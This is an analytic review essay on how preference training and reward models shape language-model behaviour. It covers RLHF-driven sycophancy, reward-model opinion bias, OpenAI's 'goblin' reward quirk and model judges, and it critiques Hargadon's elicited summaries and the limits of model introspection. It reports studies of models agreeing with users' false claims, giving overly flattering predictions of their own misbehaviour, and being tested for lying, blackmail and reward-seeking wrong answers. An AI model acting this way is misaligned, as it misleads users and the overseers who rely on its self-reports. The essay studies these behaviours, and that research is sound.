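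Ratings are the usual explanation for sycophancy. In 2022, Perez and colleagues found that models echo the views users state. Sharma and colleagues later found that raters are more likely to prefer an answer that matches the user's beliefs, even after allowing for truthfulness. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when such a preference makes a model more sycophantic. Suppose a user states something false and the starting model agrees with probability p. With β defined as before, RLHF changes that probability by

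p × (1 − p) × (A − C) / Z

A is the average of exp(reward/β) over the answers that agree with the user, C is the same average over those that correct the user, and Z is the average over all answers. Sycophancy increases when A is larger than C. If the starting model almost always corrects the mistake, p is close to zero and sycophancy usually changes little.

Even if most raters favour agreement, A may not be larger than C. When training is gentle, the result depends on the average log-odds with which raters choose an agreeing answer over a correcting one. Suppose they choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine out of ten comparisons, but choose the correction 99% of the time in the tenth. The average is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09, so a reward model that fits these choices gives corrections a higher reward on average, because the strong preference for correction in one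 comparison outweighs the slight preferences for agreement in the other nine.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia then tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The reward models scored the agreeing answers higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of questions. When they repeatedly sampled several answers and kept the one with the highest score, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the others.

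Raters may choose an answer that agrees with the user because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia suspect that this bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. They haven't tested this, but a developer could by having other people rate the same answers.

### Sycophancy before preference training

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested whether sycophancy begins in preference training. They ran three tests on three small open models at each stage of training. The first measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. The second measures how often it sides with the user's stated opinion, where 50% would be neutral. The third measures habits such as validating the user and avoiding direct guidance when the user asks for personal advice. The table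 gives the percentage of sycophantic answers. The final training stage of OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 includes reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check.

| Test | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoning a correct answer | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
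| Siding with the user's opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Flattering advice | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training increased sycophancy in four of the nine cases, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Most of the flattery in personal advice was already present after supervised fine-tuning. The largest late increase was in OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions, which rose 11.7 points in the final stage, where the reward depends on checkable results rather than anyone's approval.

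Human raters may still have had some influence, because commercial models that had already been through preference training wrote much of the SFT data. Yang and colleagues can't trace that influence, since the developers don't publish their training recipes. They found a direction in each model's internal activity that made answers more sycophantic when they strengthened it. In the preference data for all three models, the chosen answers lay further along that direction than the rejected ones. But the SFT data leaned towards sycophancy about as much overall, and the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples as preference examples.

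These results are compatible with those of Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia. If reward models score agreement above correction on a third of questions and below it on the rest, preference training should increase sycophancy on some tests and reduce it on others. The evidence supports the claim that ratings can amplify sycophancy, but not the common view that they are its main source.

### Whose opinions do reward models favour?

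Raters might also pass on their political and social opinions. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) compared seven open reward models with answers from Pew Research surveys of Americans, covering 493 questions and 60 demographic groups. Each model scored every possible answer to a question, and Elle converted the scores into percentages, treating them like the share of respondents who chose each answer. Elle then measured how similar these percentages were to people's answers, with 1 as a perfect match.

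The choice of reward model mattered more than the choice of group. On a second dataset, PRISM, which draws on people's conversations with language models, similarity to all respondents combined ranged from 0.732 to 0.930 depending on the reward model. But the groups that the reward models resembled most were largely the same. In the Pew data, the average correlation between the models' similarity rankings was 0.67, with 0.91 for income groups and 0.05 for groups defined by US citizenship. The reward models most closely matched people from the American South and people with less formal education. Respondents earning under $30,000 also ranked high, while some religious groups and people at the political extremes ranked low.

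A reward model that barely distinguishes between the options produces nearly equal percentages, which will look most like the answers of whichever group is most divided. A match with poor Southerners' answers therefore doesn't mean that the raters were poor Southerners. Elle had no data on the raters' own opinions, and reward models also inherit leanings from their base models. Most of the reward models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may match other groups better.

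Elle also prompted the reward models to answer as a member of a particular group. This usually made them match that group's opinions slightly less well, so a developer can't rely on a prompt to correct whose opinions a reward model favours.

### The goblins in ChatGPT

Feedback can also give a model a habit that is rare in human writing. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models began using goblins, gremlins and other creatures more often in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175%. The company later traced the habit to its training for an optional "Nerdy" personality. Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", nearly 80 times as many per response as other answers.

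The cause was a reward meant to encourage the playful style. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, this reward favoured answers mentioning goblins or gremlins over other answers to the same task. OpenAI attributes the quirk only to a "reward signal" and doesn't say whether people supplied the scores, though people sometimes cite the case as an example of human raters unknowingly rewarding a quirk.

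The habit of mentioning goblins spread beyond the Nerdy personality, for which OpenAI had rewarded it. As goblin mentions became more common in Nerdy answers during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI then found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) data for GPT-5.5, and explains that models' own answers can become examples for later training. A quirk that starts with a reward can therefore appear to come from SFT in the next model.

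Typicality bias makes common patterns more common, whereas the goblin reward made a rare kind of metaphor frequent. A theme may therefore recur in a model's output because of a single reward rather than because it is common in human writing.

### When a model does the rating

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia suggest that using models as raters could avoid human raters' biases. But a model that has learned to write predictably might also reward predictable writing, and so narrow the next model's writing further. Nik Khah and Bahreini tested this by following two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo 2 and Zephyr, through training. At each stage, the models wrote short stories and judged pairs of stories by the other family.

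Training made the models' stories more predictable. Surprisal per token, measured with a base model from the other family, fell by 7 to 9% for OLMo 2's stories and 24 to 25% for Zephyr's. Nearly all of this change came during SFT. But when trained models judged which of two stories was better, no model's preference for the more predictable one grew by as much as one percentage point. The test used only ten writing prompts, so it can't rule out a real increase of up to about 5 points for the pairs that differed most.

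A developer using such a judge therefore has little reason to expect that post-training strengthened its preference for predictable text. Its feedback may still favour such text, because the judge may have acquired typicality bias in pretraining. OLMo 2's base model already slightly favoured predictable stories, by about 2.6 points on an average pair, and post-training did not clearly remove that preference. GPT-4's choices in UltraFeedback also tended to favour familiar text.

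When the judges were asked which story was more creative, post-training also made their choices depend more on length and on the order in which the stories appeared. The trained judges failed a basic check that both base models passed. When one "story" was the other with its words in random order, Zephyr's SFT version chose the scrambled text as more creative 87% of the time. Every judge passed the check when asked which story was better. A developer who asks a model to reward creativity could therefore train the next model towards something quite different, though the same judge might give sensible feedback if the question were worded differently.

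## What do models say when asked to summarise human social behaviour?

Researchers can infer a model's social habits from what it writes or chooses. Some people instead ask a model to describe the recurring patterns in human writing or social behaviour, then treat its answer, an elicited summary, as evidence about people.

The case for asking a model to summarise human social behaviour rests on the amount of text it was trained on. Neuman and Coleman (2026) make a scholarly version of this case in *The Third Ambition*, where they call a language model a "condensate" of human symbolic behaviour, meaning a compressed record of how people argue, justify themselves and enforce norms. The training text runs to tens of trillions of tokens. Someone reading 15 trillion tokens of English at 250 words a minute, day and night, would need about 85,000 years.

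A model might therefore have learned regularities that no scholar has noticed. If newspapers name the donors of large gifts but not of small ones, a model will learn to predict a name after a large sum, even if no article remarks on the habit. Neuman and Coleman compare models to the telescope, which gave astronomers much more to explain but didn't by itself settle debates about the heavens.

Researchers can observe the condensate only through a model's output to a particular prompt, and a slightly different prompt may produce something else. Neuman and Coleman therefore treat outputs as hypotheses to test on people. They would count an answer as a finding if it stayed the same under systematic changes to the prompt, or if models with distinctly different training data also gave it. They say the approach would be undermined if, for example, models drifted towards generic or sanitised answers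 whatever the prompt.

Distinctly different training data is hard to find, though, and Neuman and Coleman themselves describe the text behind most modern models as "virtually identical". They also worry that post-training hides what a model learned from text, so they recommend, as a compromise, models that have learned to follow instructions but have had little training on values. That probably helps less than they hope, because supervised fine-tuning alone can remove much of a base model's variety, and its examples often come from assistants already trained on preferences.

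Most of the studies that Neuman and Coleman review give models dilemmas, surveys or stories and record their responses, rather than asking for summaries. Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, had ChatGPT retell a story several times and counted how much of the stereotype-consistent and stereotype-inconsistent material remained. ChatGPT never had to say anything about stereotypes, whereas a model asked for a summary states the pattern directly, and no such count is made.

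### Hargadon's experiment

In April 2026 the blogger Steve Hargadon used summaries elicited from language models to ask what the whole written record reveals about human nature. *Understanding Humanity* (Hargadon, 2026) starts from the idea that the record shows how people describe themselves, which may differ from what they do. On this view, stories survive because they are useful to the groups that tell them. Hargadon therefore looks for evidence in the gap between what people claim (the "manifest" layer) and what the way they claim it reveals (the "latent" layer). For example, if thousands of unrelated texts describe generosity in language also used for reputation and social position, the association may reveal something that no author meant to say.

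Hargadon gave the same prompt to Claude, ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini, Qwen and Manus. The prompt included evolutionary psychology as the framework and the distinction between manifest and latent, but none of Hargadon's own conclusions. Hargadon asked each system for eight to ten recurring patterns in how people describe themselves, the gap between claim and reality in each, and an honest account of the system's biases. DeepSeek declined, saying the request was beyond its scope, and suggested another topic.

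Claude answered first, and the rest of the inquiry started from its eight patterns. Claude then compared the six responses, and the table gives its list of the main themes and the systems that named them.

| Theme | Named by |
|---|---|
| Hierarchies need a story that justifies them | All six |
| Generosity builds reputation | All six |
| Enemies unite groups | All six |
| Romantic love works because couples can't see their own calculations | All six |
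| People present their motives as more moral than they are | All six |
| A lost golden age justifies what people do now | Five of six |
| Experts restrict access to knowledge in the name of quality | Claude |
| Belief in moral progress protects the present order | Claude |
| The universe rewards virtue and punishes vice | Grok |
| Noble or pure descent matters | Gemini |
| Everyone has a true inner self | Qwen |
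| Visible self-denial earns prestige | ChatGPT |
| Punishment is justice, and family loyalty is sacred | Manus |

Many of these claims are sensible, but the responses often overstate them. Claude wrote that people have narrated every war of conquest in the written record as a return to something. In Thucydides, however, the Athenian envoys at Melos set aside any claim of right and tell the islanders that the strong do what they can. Claude also wrote that solidarity within a group depends on a threat from outside. But participants in Rahal and Schulze Spüntrup's study favoured people who had merely been grouped with them by a colour task, even though no one was threatening them.

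### A prompt that contained its own answer

The prompt was a request for gaps between what people claim and what really drives them, and it included a theory that explains such gaps by competition and advantage. A system that follows this prompt has to list hidden self-interested motives. The fifth theme in the table, that people present their motives as more moral than they are, is little more than the prompt's premise. Claude's comparison attributes this theme to every system, although Claude's list of eight patterns doesn't include it as a separate item.

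Hargadon did not run two controls that would have been equally useful. One was to ask the same systems, in neutral words, what patterns they find in how people describe themselves, to check how much the framework mattered. The other was to give the same prompt to people, such as a dozen psychology students. If the students also came up with hierarchy, generosity, enemies and love, then the models' enormous training sets would have added little to what an undergraduate course teaches. Hargadon also reports only one response per system, so we can't tell whether Grok would have named cosmic justice again on a second try, or whether Claude would have kept its theme of moral progress.

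Another weakness was that Claude judged the agreement. Claude's list came first, and the comparison used it as the standard for what the other systems had missed. The judgement also left a lot of room for discretion. Claude's theme was "The Hierarchy That Must Be Denied", Gemini's was "The Divine Mandate" and Qwen's was "Meritocratic Justification of Hierarchy". Denying that ranks exist, attributing them to God and saying that people earned them are different claims. A reader could reasonably count one theme or three, but Claude called the finding "identical across all six". Content analysts deal with this problem by writing a coding scheme in advance and checking that independent coders apply it in the same way.

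The post also treats missing answers as support. Only Claude named the gatekeeping of knowledge, and it suggested that the other systems might have missed it because their makers engage in gatekeeping. It also suggested that the other systems barely mentioned moral progress because the theme "may be too close to see". Hargadon read DeepSeek's refusal as an example of another of Claude's patterns, that societies place certain subjects beyond analysis, and linked the refusal to Chinese government oversight. But Qwen, which is also Chinese, answered the same prompt in full, so oversight alone can't explain the refusal.

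One exchange came close to testing how much the prompt affected the answers. Hargadon told Claude it was surprising that no system had mentioned two patterns: the laxer sexual rules that elites apply to themselves and the prevalence of secret societies. Claude, which had left both out of its list, then described them at length and said that the first runs through history "with striking consistency". It explained the omissions by saying that training teaches models which truths are too destabilising to volunteer. Both patterns may be real, but Claude presented them confidently after a single remark from the user, and its explanation for omitting them would work equally well for any pattern a user suggested.

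It is hard to think of a result that would have counted against the method under these rules of interpretation. Agreement between systems is taken as confirmation of a pattern, a theme that only one system names as evidence of that system's special insight, and a theme that none of them names as too dangerous to mention.

### Was Manus a separate witness?

Hargadon counts six systems from different organisations, but one of them, Manus, is an agent, a program that plans and carries out tasks by calling a language model. Its co-founder Yichao Ji says in *Context Engineering for AI Agents* (2025) that the company built on other companies' leading models instead of training its own so that it could ship improvements within hours.

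In March 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that Manus ran on Claude and on versions of Qwen that the company had trained further. The Decoder's *Chinese AI agent Manus uses Claude Sonnet and open source technology* identified the Claude model as an early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Manus may have switched models by April 2026, and Hargadon doesn't say which model produced its answer. But Claude and Qwen were also participants, so if Manus was still using either one, the experiment had at most five separate models, and one of them answered twice.

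Manus can also browse the web, and Ji says a typical task takes around 50 tool calls. Claude's response described Manus as the most academically rigorous participant because only Manus cited published papers, including work on costly signalling and self-deception. But an agent can cite papers it has looked up without any special insight into its training text. Hargadon doesn't report whether Manus searched before answering. If it did, its agreement with the others shows mainly that the literature contains these theories.

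### The limits Hargadon states

Hargadon published the full responses and marked which passages Claude had written, so readers can check much of this. The post says that training text over-represents literate, Western and modern societies, and that human feedback adds a bias towards politeness and consensus. It acknowledges that agreement between the systems isn't proof, since they may share biased data, a tendency of their architecture or exposure to the same evolutionary psychology. It also reports ChatGPT's warning against "explanatory greed", which means redescribing every human motive as adaptive until no evidence could contradict the theory. The post lists this warning among ChatGPT's distinctive contributions, but it is also a serious objection to the prompt's own framework.

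*Understanding the Human Condition* (Hargadon, 2026), posted four days later, drops most of this caution. It describes six independent systems trained on different data, whereas the first post called the datasets overlapping. It credits the six systems with all eight of Claude's patterns, although by Claude's own account two of those patterns were Claude's alone. It also argues that the patterns must be genuine because they survive the "contamination" of human feedback. But this assumes that feedback works against the patterns. If raters like worldly-wise remarks about human motives, feedback would have reinforced them.

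### How far the question shapes the answer

Prompt wording can strongly affect such answers, just as naming Asch's experiment changed how gpt-oss-120B behaved in Bose's line task. Models also describe themselves differently when they can tell what a question is for. In Stanford HAI's interview *Large language models just want to be liked*, researchers describe giving models a 100-question personality test, either one question at a time or in batches. Once a batch reached 20 questions, the answers moved towards the socially desirable end of each trait. When the researchers told a model that it was taking a personality test, its answers shifted from the start.

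A loaded question can also produce agreement between systems. The Substack post *Asking AI to confess* shows replies to a prompt that demanded one first-person sentence, without qualifiers, on how "you keep us scattered" so that people never organise. ChatGPT's reply was about endless personalised urgencies, Gemini's about outrage loops, and Grok's about tiny rewards and outrage triggers. These similar replies from three companies' products are weak evidence of a plot, because the prompt assumed there was one and called the exercise a thought experiment.

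The language of a question also affects the answer, especially for claims about all of humanity. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) compares models' estimates of norms about behaviour such as swearing, flirting and laughing out loud with surveys from up to 85 societies. The models made societies look more alike than they are. For 16 societies, the researchers also asked in the local language, which restored 22% of the variation missing from the English answers for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 53% for GPT-5.4 and 69% for Claude Opus 4.6. Hargadon's prompt was in English and asked about the full breadth of the record, so phrases in the answers such as "every civilization" deserve particular suspicion.

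### Four ways to reach the same sentence

All six systems' summaries included the idea that people describe generosity as selfless, but that it builds the giver's reputation. A model could produce this claim by reproducing a theory, following the prompt's framing, giving the kind of answer raters liked, or generalising over many texts.

A model could most easily answer by recalling the theory of costly signalling. Researchers have long used this theory to argue that visible giving shows that the giver has spare resources and makes them a more attractive ally. A model could repeat this claim from textbooks and articles without drawing on any letters or diaries. Claude's answer named the theory and Manus cited work on it, so recall probably played some part. If so, the models should do much worse when asked about a behaviour for which nobody has published a theory of hidden motives.

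A model could have written the sentence by following the prompt's frame, with almost no knowledge of the subject. The prompt required a claimed motive, a hidden motive and an evolutionary reason. Generosity is an obvious behaviour to choose, people claim it is selfless, and an evolutionary account needs the hidden motive to bring some advantage, such as status. One could test this by reversing the prompt and asking where people claim selfish motives for kind acts. A model might answer that donors talk about tax relief because they are embarrassed to seem sentimental. If it gave both answers with equal confidence, it would be fitting its answers to whatever frame the user supplied.

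Raters could favour the same sentence because of how it sounds. A remark that an admired behaviour is really about something else seems perceptive, and it pleases a user who already thinks so. Hargadon's prompt made the user's outlook clear, and reward models sometimes score agreement with the user above correction. Typicality bias would have the same effect, since generosity is probably one of the most familiar examples of behaviour said to have a hidden motive. Researchers haven't established that raters prefer such remarks, but they could test this by comparing an assistant with its base model. If ratings are responsible, the base model should make these remarks less often when it continues an ordinary essay about generosity.

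The model could also have learned the connection from many ordinary texts, such as obituaries, fundraising letters and inscriptions on hospital wings. Gifts in these texts often come with names, titles and thanks, and the model might put that association into words. Hargadon's argument depends on this happening. However, a model can use an association to predict text without being able to describe it, as the smallest GPT-2 did with group favouritism. Researchers have to test separately whether larger models can report what was in their training data.

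Claude made one checkable claim about generosity, that altruism in the written record is "almost never anonymous". A researcher could sample a few thousand passages about gifts and count how many name the giver. Even if nearly all did, that wouldn't show that people give for the sake of their reputation, because people who give in secret are rarely written about.

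## Can a model report what was in its training data?

When Claude wrote that altruism in the written record is "almost never anonymous", it had no copy of that record to consult. A model keeps the parameters that training produced but not the text. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, indexed the full pretraining corpus of two open OLMo models. The corpus contains 7.4 trillion tokens and takes up about 27 terabytes. The smaller model's 7 billion parameters fit into about 14 gigabytes, roughly a two-thousandth of the space.

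Training doesn't produce a list of documents or a count of their themes. When a model writes "this pattern recurs across my training data," it generates the sentence one token at a time, like any other, so the claim may be true but isn't based on a count. Even reciting a passage word for word doesn't prove that the passage was in the training data. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) reports that after researchers removed passages from a model's training text and retrained it, the model could still complete some of them exactly.

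A model's answer about generosity could draw on three kinds of knowledge:

- Knowledge of the subject, such as what researchers have found about why people give.
- Knowledge of its own behaviour, such as how often it names the donor when it writes a story about a gift.
- Knowledge of its corpus, such as what share of the passages about gifts in its training text name the donor.

Someone who asks a model to summarise the written record wants the third kind, but the first is enough to produce a convincing answer.

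### Checking claims against an open corpus

The direct test would be to ask a model how often various themes occur in its training text and compare its answers with counts. We found no study that does this. The closest is by Mozafari and colleagues, who asked models how popular 2,000 people, places, organisations, artworks and products are. Half had names among the most frequent in the corpus, and half had names among the rarest. The models scored each name's popularity from 0 to 1,000 and also judged which of two names was more popular.

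The table shows how closely the larger model's rankings matched the corpus counts, where 1 is a perfect match. It also shows the result for Wikipedia page views, which don't depend on the model.

| | Wikipedia page views | Model's scores | Model's comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| All names | 0.755 | 0.753 | 0.795 |
| Most frequent names | 0.408 | 0.358 | 0.509 |
| Rarest names | 0.101 | 0.243 | 0.308 |

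Mozafari and colleagues conclude that frequency in the corpus largely explains the models' judgements. But overall, page views matched the corpus counts about as well as the models' judgements did, so a model that had only learned what is famous could produce much the same result. The study doesn't report how well the models' judgements matched page views, which would help to separate the two explanations. The best hint that the judgements partly reflect the corpus itself comes from the rare names, where the model matched the counts better than page views did, although a correlation of 0.3 is weak.

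Names are also much easier to count than themes. According to *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026), a researcher with an index of the corpus can count an exact phrase in about thirty milliseconds, but the count misses a sentence reprinted with a different style of quotation mark. A theme such as "generosity builds reputation" has no fixed wording to search for.

### Claims to know a fact

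Researchers have also tested whether models can tell which facts they learned. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) used 2,226 dated facts about the United States, such as monthly inflation figures, share prices and interest rate decisions. In one version of each question, the model only had to choose the right value from a short list. In another, each value appeared twice, once with a statement that the model knew it and once with an admission that it was guessing. They measured accuracy on 1,340 of the facts, leaving out figures that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's.

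GPT-5 got 76% of those facts right, where guessing would give about 27%, but it claimed to know only 38% of the full set. If it guessed whenever it didn't know, an accuracy of 76% would mean it knew about two-thirds of them. GPT-5 may have claimed knowledge only when it was very sure. Llama 3.3 70B, by contrast, claimed to know about events up to early 2023, even though its accuracy fell to chance for facts after mid-2021.

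When the researchers told GPT-5 to answer as though the outcome still lay in the future, its claims of prior knowledge fell from 39% to 1%, while its accuracy barely changed. The drop isn't surprising, since the model was told to pretend, but it shows that a change of wording can remove a model's claims to know something without affecting what it has learned.

Some statements that models make about themselves come from example answers they were trained on. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, traced chatbots' stock denial of being conscious through the training of small open models with 410 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The denial was almost absent from the pretraining text but common in the dialogues that people had deliberately selected for supervised fine-tuning. Stock phrases about training data may well have the same origin, though Šekrst didn't trace those.

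Šekrst argues that a model's statement is evidence about its internal state only if the statement is about that model and depends on the state it reports. On this view, a denial of consciousness that a model was trained to give is no better evidence than a claim of consciousness it was trained to make. By the same standard, a model's claim about its training data is informative only if the model would have said something different after training on different data.

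### Asking models what they would do

Self-reports about behaviour are easier to check, because researchers can run the model and see what it does. Blandfort and Pawar (2026) ran this check in *Strangers to Themselves* on six small or mid-sized models and on Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They tested the last three both with and without reasoning, which made twelve entries in total.

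The nine evaluations covered demographic bias, factual knowledge, giving in to users, choosing wrong answers that earn more points, misusing tools under pressure, lying under pressure, and blackmail or similar harm in invented scenarios. Two more had the model act as an airline customer service agent and measured how often it broke the rules or transferred the customer to a human.

Each evaluation measures a behaviour under many conditions. For example, the evaluation on giving in to users measures, for each academic subject, how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user insists on a different one. Blandfort and Pawar asked each model to predict, for each condition, in how many of 100 situations it would show the behaviour, then correlated these predictions with the measured rates. A model that gave the same number for every condition scored zero. The table shows averages over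 all models and evaluations.

| What the prediction was based on | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| A description of the situation, asked about itself | 0.04 |
| The same description, asked about AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| The model's own results under other conditions | 0.19 |
| The same results, given to a different model | 0.28 |
| The exact test items, asked about itself | 0.24 |
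| The exact test items, asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| The exact test items, average of other models' answers about themselves | 0.35 |
| Other models' average measured behaviour | 0.53 |

Models' self-reports were almost useless when the models saw only a description. Seeing the exact items helped, but the models did just as well when the question was about "capable AI agents in general". This generic-subject control is the most useful part of the study because it shows that the accuracy didn't come from a model's special knowledge of itself. The answers based on exact items also fitted other models' behaviour (0.25) almost as well as the answering model's own (0.27).

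The 0.53 isn't a fair rival to self-report, because someone first has to test all the other models. It shows how much models have in common, which raises the possibility that there was little individual behaviour for them to report. Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much there was:

individual share = 1 − (r / c)²

Here r is the correlation between a model's behaviour and the other models' average, and c is the highest correlation that a perfect prediction could reach given the noise in the measurements. If r is 0.6 and c is 0.9, about 56% of the reliable variation is specific to the individual model. Estimates of this share ranged from about 4% for factual knowledge to about 97% for breaking the airline's rules. So models did differ in some of the evaluations, and their self-reports mostly did not reflect the differences. But the airline result is weaker evidence against self-reports than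 it looks, because even with the test items the model saw only the start of a long conversation and had to predict how it would end.

Frontier models showed no clear advantage over smaller ones at self-report on the four evaluations that allowed a comparison. The estimated advantage was 0.02, with a margin of error from −0.12 to 0.17, so frontier models could still be somewhat better.

One result suggests a little self-knowledge. After adjusting for other models' average behaviour, predictions based on the exact items still correlated at 0.12 with the model's behaviour. Most of this correlation came from demographic bias and giving in to users. It might reflect self-knowledge, or a good reading of the items that the other models' average doesn't capture. An earlier sign of self-knowledge, on tool misuse and factual knowledge, disappeared in the final test. It was one of three failed predictions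 out of thirteen fixed in advance.

### A flattering shift

Models usually gave more favourable answers when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, the rates they predicted for themselves were 15 percentage points lower on average, or 9 points lower when they saw the exact items. On factual knowledge, where a high rate is good, naming the model raised the prediction by 7 points, so the models weren't simply predicting lower numbers for themselves.

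This is partly because the two questions elicit different kinds of answer. When asked what "you" would do, a model often states a policy, such as "I would not", and gives a rate of exactly zero, whereas it estimates a frequency when asked about a typical agent. Models also denied the behaviour more when the prompt made it sound worse. In the evaluation about wrong answers that earn more points, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's average prediction fell from 75% to zero once the prompt described the behaviour explicitly.

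The more flattering answer is sometimes the more accurate one. In the same evaluation, models given only a description underestimated their own rates by 2 points on average, while their estimates for AI agents in general were 31 points above the models' measured rates. Blandfort and Pawar also decided to analyse the shift after seeing the final results, so it needs a new test.

The shift resembles how people in the study by Carlson and colleagues remembered being more generous than they had been. But those people were recalling their own actions, whereas the models were making predictions, and could have learned to predict this way from example answers full of good intentions. Hargadon also asked each system for an honest account of its own biases. On this evidence, such accounts probably describe AI assistants in general, and somewhat too favorably.

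### Evidence that models know something about themselves

In some experiments, models have predicted their own behaviour better than other models could. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict properties of their own answers, such as the second character of a completion or whether a number would be even, then trained other models on the same data about the first model. On new datasets, Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own answers 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o, the stronger model, predicted them. When the researchers changed a model's behaviour with further training, its predictions about itself changed too.

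This is good evidence, but only for a narrow ability. Before the special training, models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. After it, they still couldn't predict properties of long outputs such as stories. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model simulates its answer internally and identifies the property from that simulation. Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on the models' own behaviour. The models' self-predictions improved, but the training also changed the behaviour they were predicting, and the gains did not transfer broadly to other evaluations.

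Work by Betley and colleagues comes closer to the question of training data. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, describe how Betley and colleagues trained models to have a particular habit, such as writing insecure code. The models could then state the habit ("The code I write is insecure"), although nobody had trained them to describe it. A follow-up, *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025), found that the smallest possible LoRA adapter can produce this effect, and that the effect is specific to the kind of behaviour trained.

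So a model can sometimes say what its fine-tuning examples had in common. But those examples all taught one habit, while a theme in the pretraining text is scattered among trillions of unrelated tokens. Another possible explanation, from Song and colleagues, is that the pretraining text had already linked unsafe code with people's admissions of writing it.

Song and colleagues tested 21 open models. They compared the probabilities a model gave to two similar sentences, one grammatical and one not, then asked the model which was better English. Both methods usually identified the grammatical sentence. On the less obvious pairs, though, the strength of a model's stated preference correlated at most 0.25 with its own probabilities. Its stated preferences matched its own probabilities no better than those of a nearly identical model, such as one trained in the same way from a different random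 starting point. Binder and colleagues compared less similar models, so some of Llama's advantage may come from differences between the models. Song and colleagues accept that larger commercial models might do better on their test.

In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) report that models without special training also predict themselves better than other models predict them (p = 0.021). The tasks included naming a word that would appear in the model's next answer, guessing which version of a question had produced an answer, and recovering a secret word from clues. This comparison doesn't show whether asking a model about AI models in general would have worked as well. In the clue game, a model may also do well because the same word associations produced both the clues and the guess, which requires no knowledge of itself.

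In another task, Naphade and colleagues asked models to predict, without reasoning, what they would choose in a moral dilemma after reasoning. GPT-5.2's predictions were closer to its eventual choices than its immediate answers were. The researchers interpret this as the model having access to its future behaviour. Asking for a prediction could also have made the model consider the dilemma more broadly. The researchers suspect this themselves, based on the internal workings of a smaller model.

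Concept injection provides the evidence that is hardest to explain from the prompt alone. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) describes an experiment in which Lindsey, at Anthropic, added a pattern representing some concept directly to the internal activity of Claude models. The models could detect the added pattern with some accuracy. The prompt gave no clue, so the models must have used their own internal activity.

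Singh and colleagues object that the models may only have detected that something was unusual, since every altered state in Lindsey's trials was also an unusual one. They added trials in which the prompt alone pushed the model towards a concept. Four open-weight models often reported tampering in these trials too, even though they had been told to distinguish tampering from the effect of a prompt. The Claude model that Lindsey used might distinguish the two better, but outsiders can't run the test on it.

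Singh and colleagues also re-examined tests in which models predict labels that researchers calculated from the models' internal activity. Simple classifiers that saw only the input text did at least as well as the models, so success on those tests doesn't require access to internal activity.

### From behaviour to training data

None of these experiments asked a model about its training data, so they provide only indirect evidence about such claims. Binder and colleagues define introspection as knowledge that can't be derived from the training data, so their positive result doesn't suggest that models can describe that data. A model's ability to detect a change in its current internal activity doesn't suggest this either.

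It should be harder for a model to report on its training data than to predict its own answer. When a model processes a prompt, it may have some access to the answer it is about to give, but it can't reread its training text. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that no single run of a model represents how often it behaves a certain way across many situations. The same is probably true of how often a theme occurs across trillions of training tokens.

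Pretraining directly rewards a model for matching the statistics of its text, but not for keeping track of its own behaviour. The model's parameters do retain some information about frequency. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) uses a model's internal features, rather than its answers, to estimate how often terms occurred in its training data. But a model may be unable to report such information accurately. In Song and colleagues' tests, models' stated judgements only loosely matched the probabilities they gave to sentences.

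The generic-subject control would work for training data too. A researcher could ask a model how often donors are anonymous "in your training data", then ask the same about English writing in general. If the answers were the same, mentioning training data would add only apparent authority. Both answers might still be roughly right, because a large corpus resembles English writing in general.

A decisive test would therefore need themes that are common in one corpus and rare in another. Public indexes already cover the training text of two open model families, Pythia and OLMo 2. Base models don't answer questions reliably, so researchers could give both the same instruction training and then ask each how common the themes are in its own training text. If the answers followed the differences between the two corpora, they would be the first direct evidence that a model can report what it was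 trained on.

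## How closely do different models agree?

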